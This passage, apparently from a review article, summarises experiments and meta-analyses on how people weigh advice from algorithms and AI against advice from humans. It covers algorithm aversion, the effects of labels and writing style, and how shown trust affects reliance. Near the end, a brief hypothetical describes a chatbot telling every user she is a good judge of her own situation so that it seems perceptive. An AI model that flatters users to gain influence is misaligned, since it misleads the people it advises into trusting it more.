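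People chose the algorithm less often when the alternative was their own judgment. Using the airline task, Logg and colleagues had 403 people choose which estimate would determine their bonus, before seeing any results. Participants chose the algorithm's estimate over another participant's 88% of the time, and over their own 66% of the time. Some apparent aversion to algorithms is therefore a preference for one's own opinion, which people also show when the advisor is human.

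The last experiment compared 301 online workers with 70 U.S. national security professionals. The online workers gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than from people, while the professionals gave little weight to either. Logg and colleagues conclude that discounting the advice made the professionals less accurate. The experiment used only three forecasting questions, so it is weak evidence that experts are generally less accurate when they ignore algorithms. On one question, the advice gave a 12% chance of sanctions over a cyber attack, and the sanctions happened. By Brier score, the advice on the three questions was worse overall than answering "50%" every time.

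### Does one bad error drive people away?

If visible errors explain why the two sets of results differ, people should stop following a machine's advice sooner than a person's after the same mistake. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (2023), tested this with 87 people who played managers of a flood protection organization. In each of ten rounds, participants predicted a river's water level, saw a forecast from an algorithm or a human expert, and could revise their prediction. The first forecast was so bad that following it cost participants 30% of their starting money, but the other nine were good.

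The experiment did not confirm that people reduced their use of the algorithm's advice more than their use of the expert's after the error. Over all ten rounds, people gave an average weight of 0.40 to the algorithm's advice and 0.31 to the expert's, and their use of the algorithm's advice grew more over time.

Leffrang and colleagues' result doesn't refute Dietvorst and colleagues' finding, because with only about 45 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Participants also saw the advisor's average error over 34 earlier periods, so they had reason to treat the bad forecast as an exception. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiment, the statistical model for business students was off by about 23 percentile places on average, so errors were normal for it. People may forgive a machine more readily for one large error than for many moderate ones, but neither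 experiment tested that directly.

### Tasks where people want a human

*Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis of consumer research, pools 440 results from 76,142 people and finds that people respond slightly less favourably to AI than to humans, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who deals with a human will respond more favourably than one who deals with an AI about 56% of the time. The 0.21 average combines very different situations and doesn't measure how much weight people give to advice.

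*AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a meta-analysis of 163 studies, proposes that people favour AI when they think it is more capable than a human and see no need to tailor the decision to an individual. Where either condition was missing, people preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations. MIT's *How we really judge AI* presents the meta-analysis as a way to reconcile the findings from 2015 and 2019.

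People also responded more favourably to AI when researchers asked about their attitudes than when they measured behaviour, and when each participant dealt with only one kind of advisor. People favoured AI more as a physical robot than as a program.

The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarizes another meta-analysis with a similar result. People who only evaluated advice rated human and AI advice about equally, but people who had to decide whether to follow it preferred a human. For example, people were more willing to adopt a health plan if a human recommended it, but they rated an AI's plan just as highly when they didn't have to act on it. The preference for humans was weaker when the decision had little personal relevance.

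This fits the experiments by Logg and colleagues fairly well. Participants had to act on the advice, but none of the tasks concerned their own lives. Even in the dating task, they judged what one stranger would think of another. A patient who wants advice about an operation has more reason to worry that a program will overlook something particular to her.

People may also presume that a machine is good at some tasks and not others. In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, Fu and Hanaki (2024) asked students to estimate how much of a news article a human had written, when an older language model had written the rest. The students relied more on ChatGPT's advice than on their peers'. People could reasonably think that one language model will recognize another's writing, whether or not this is true.

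In a master's dissertation, Roberts asked 384 people to make investment decisions and found that they gave more weight to advice labelled as human than to advice labelled as AI. The weight they gave the AI's advice didn't depend on the size of the stakes or on whether they were deciding for themselves or for someone else. The second result suggests that personal relevance isn't the main reason people prefer human advice.

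The answer also depends on which human the machine is compared with. Logg and colleagues mostly compared an algorithm with ordinary participants, and the algorithm's advice received 0.10 to 0.16 more weight. Önkal and colleagues' students gave a financial analyst's advice 0.23 more weight than a taxi driver's. A machine could therefore easily have more influence than one person and less than another, even if people have no general preference for or against machines.

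### People discount AI advice too

In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) had 69 people play a city manager making forecasts about municipal tasks. Participants made a first forecast, saw numerical advice presented as coming from their organization's AI, a personal AI assistant or a human expert, and then made a final forecast.

In some rounds, participants saw advice from both AI systems. Liu and Sinchaisri's model describes how a person might combine them:

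final estimate = (own estimate + a × organization's advice + p × assistant's advice) / (1 + a + p)

Here a and p measure how precise she thinks each source is compared with her own estimate. If she thinks all three estimates are equally precise, a and p are both 1, and her own estimate gets a third of the weight. Participants in the experiment gave their first forecasts roughly that weight, so they did not clearly favour their own forecasts over the AI advice.

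Liu and Sinchaisri also point out that an organization can often predict what a widely available assistant will say by asking it the same question. If the right answer is 100 and the assistant says 120, the organization could recommend 80, so that an employee who averages the two ends up at 100. A simple policy of this kind reduced participants' average error but didn't eliminate it. An employee who never consults the assistant would be left with 80, which is 20 too low. When getting the assistant's advice took an extra step, some participants didn't try, and others tried but failed.

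Discounting is easier to see in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 400 employees in South Korea to divide a hypothetical pension balance among 11 investment products, with a bonus that depended on how the investments performed. Each person then saw an AI recommendation for either an aggressive or a conservative portfolio and could revise their allocation.

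Choi and colleagues placed every portfolio on a scale from 0 (the conservative recommendation) to 1 (the aggressive one). Each person received one of the two recommendations at random. The two groups' average final positions would have differed by 1 if everyone had adopted the advice, and by about 0 if everyone had ignored it. They differed by about 0.37. Because the advice was assigned at random, this difference can't come from changes people would have made anyway.

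The average again combines two groups. Nineteen per cent of participants didn't revise. Of those who did, 95% moved toward the advice, and they went about halfway. A short explanation of the recommendation made no detectable difference.

Choi and colleagues found that people keep much of their first answer when an AI advises them, but their experiment had no human advisor, so it doesn't show whether people would have kept more or less with one. The figure of 0.37 matches the average weight that Bailey and colleagues found for human advisors described in neutral terms, but a difference between portfolios isn't the same measure as the weight of a single number. The experiment also doesn't show whether people kept too much of their first answer. The aggressive advice led people to take more risk for a higher expected return, with no detectable change in return relative to risk, so neither recommendation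 was simply correct.

### Is it the label or the writing?

In most label experiments, the advice is just a number. A chatbot's advice also has a recognizable style, and people may react to that style even if nobody tells them where the advice came from. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, varied style and label separately. They wrote advice on eight money problems in three styles: the neutral, analytical style of an AI, the structured style of a certified financial planner, and the informal style of an online forum. For each problem, the facts, figures and recommendation stayed the same. Some of the 285 participants saw the correct label, some saw a wrong one and some saw none.

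Participants rated the planner's style 0.20 to 0.47 standard deviations above the AI's on nine of ten measures, including clarity, trust and willingness to follow the advice. Participants who saw no labels also preferred the planner's style, on eight of the ten. So a preference for "human" advice can partly be a preference for how it is written. No planner wrote these texts, and a language model could imitate the style without a planner's training or accountability.

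Labels also affected ratings. The text in the AI's style got ratings 0.47 standard deviations higher with an expert label than with no label, both for overall quality and for how well it fitted the situation. This doesn't show a penalty for being an AI, because the comparison is with no label rather than an AI label. In the main analysis, the AI-style text also seemed to fit the situation better when it was correctly labelled as AI than when it had no label, by 0.40 standard deviations. With a wrong label, the increase was 0.42. Having any label seems to have mattered more for fit than which label it was, but only the wrong label clearly improved ratings of overall quality.

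The same researchers' *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) reports a further task in which participants ranked all three styles for a new problem. They liked the planner's style best even when the texts had no labels. The two papers evidently use the same data, so this result isn't independent confirmation. Both describe 285 U.S. adults and the same eight problems, labels and exclusion rules.

All these results are ratings of short texts, and nobody had to act on the advice. That matters because people in the meta-analyses reacted less favourably to AI when they did have to act. Every version also made the same recommendation, so the experiment doesn't show whether a label or a style makes people better at rejecting bad advice.

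### Advisors who show trust

A human advisor can also gain influence through their relationship with the person they advise. Haran and Weisel (2025), in *Trust is a two-way street*, studied what happens when an advisor shows trust in that person. They tested 1,599 people across four experiments and a study of a workplace scenario.

Each experiment began with a game in which the future advisor had 10 points and gave the judge either all 10 or one. The experimenters tripled whatever the advisor gave, and the judge could later return as much of it as she liked. An advisor who gave all 10 therefore showed trust that the judge would return a fair share. The judge then made estimates with the advisor's help.

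Judges gave more weight to advice from people who had trusted them, even though willingness to share points is a poor indicator of how well someone can estimate. They gave this extra weight to good and bad advice alike, so they discounted good advice less but relied too much on poor advice.

Haran and Weisel found evidence for two explanations. Judges wanted to return the favour, and they thought the trusting advisors were more competent. Wanting to return the favour can't be the full explanation, because judges responded similarly to advisors who had shown trust in someone else.

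All of these advisors were people, so the experiments don't show whether a machine could gain influence in the same way. People would probably feel less need to return a favour to a machine, since a program gains nothing from getting points back and people tend to feel less moral concern for artificial partners. The impression of competence might carry over to machines more easily. A chatbot that tells a user she is a good judge of her own situation could seem perceptive, even if it tells every user the same thing.

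A fair test would have a person and a program transfer the same number of points to participants, then give the same mixture of good and bad advice. It would also need a version in which the points go to somebody else, to show whether participants follow the advice to return a favour or because the transfer makes the advisor seem competent. If the transfer led participants to give the program's advice more weight only when the advice was good, they would be responding differently from Haran and Weisel's judges.
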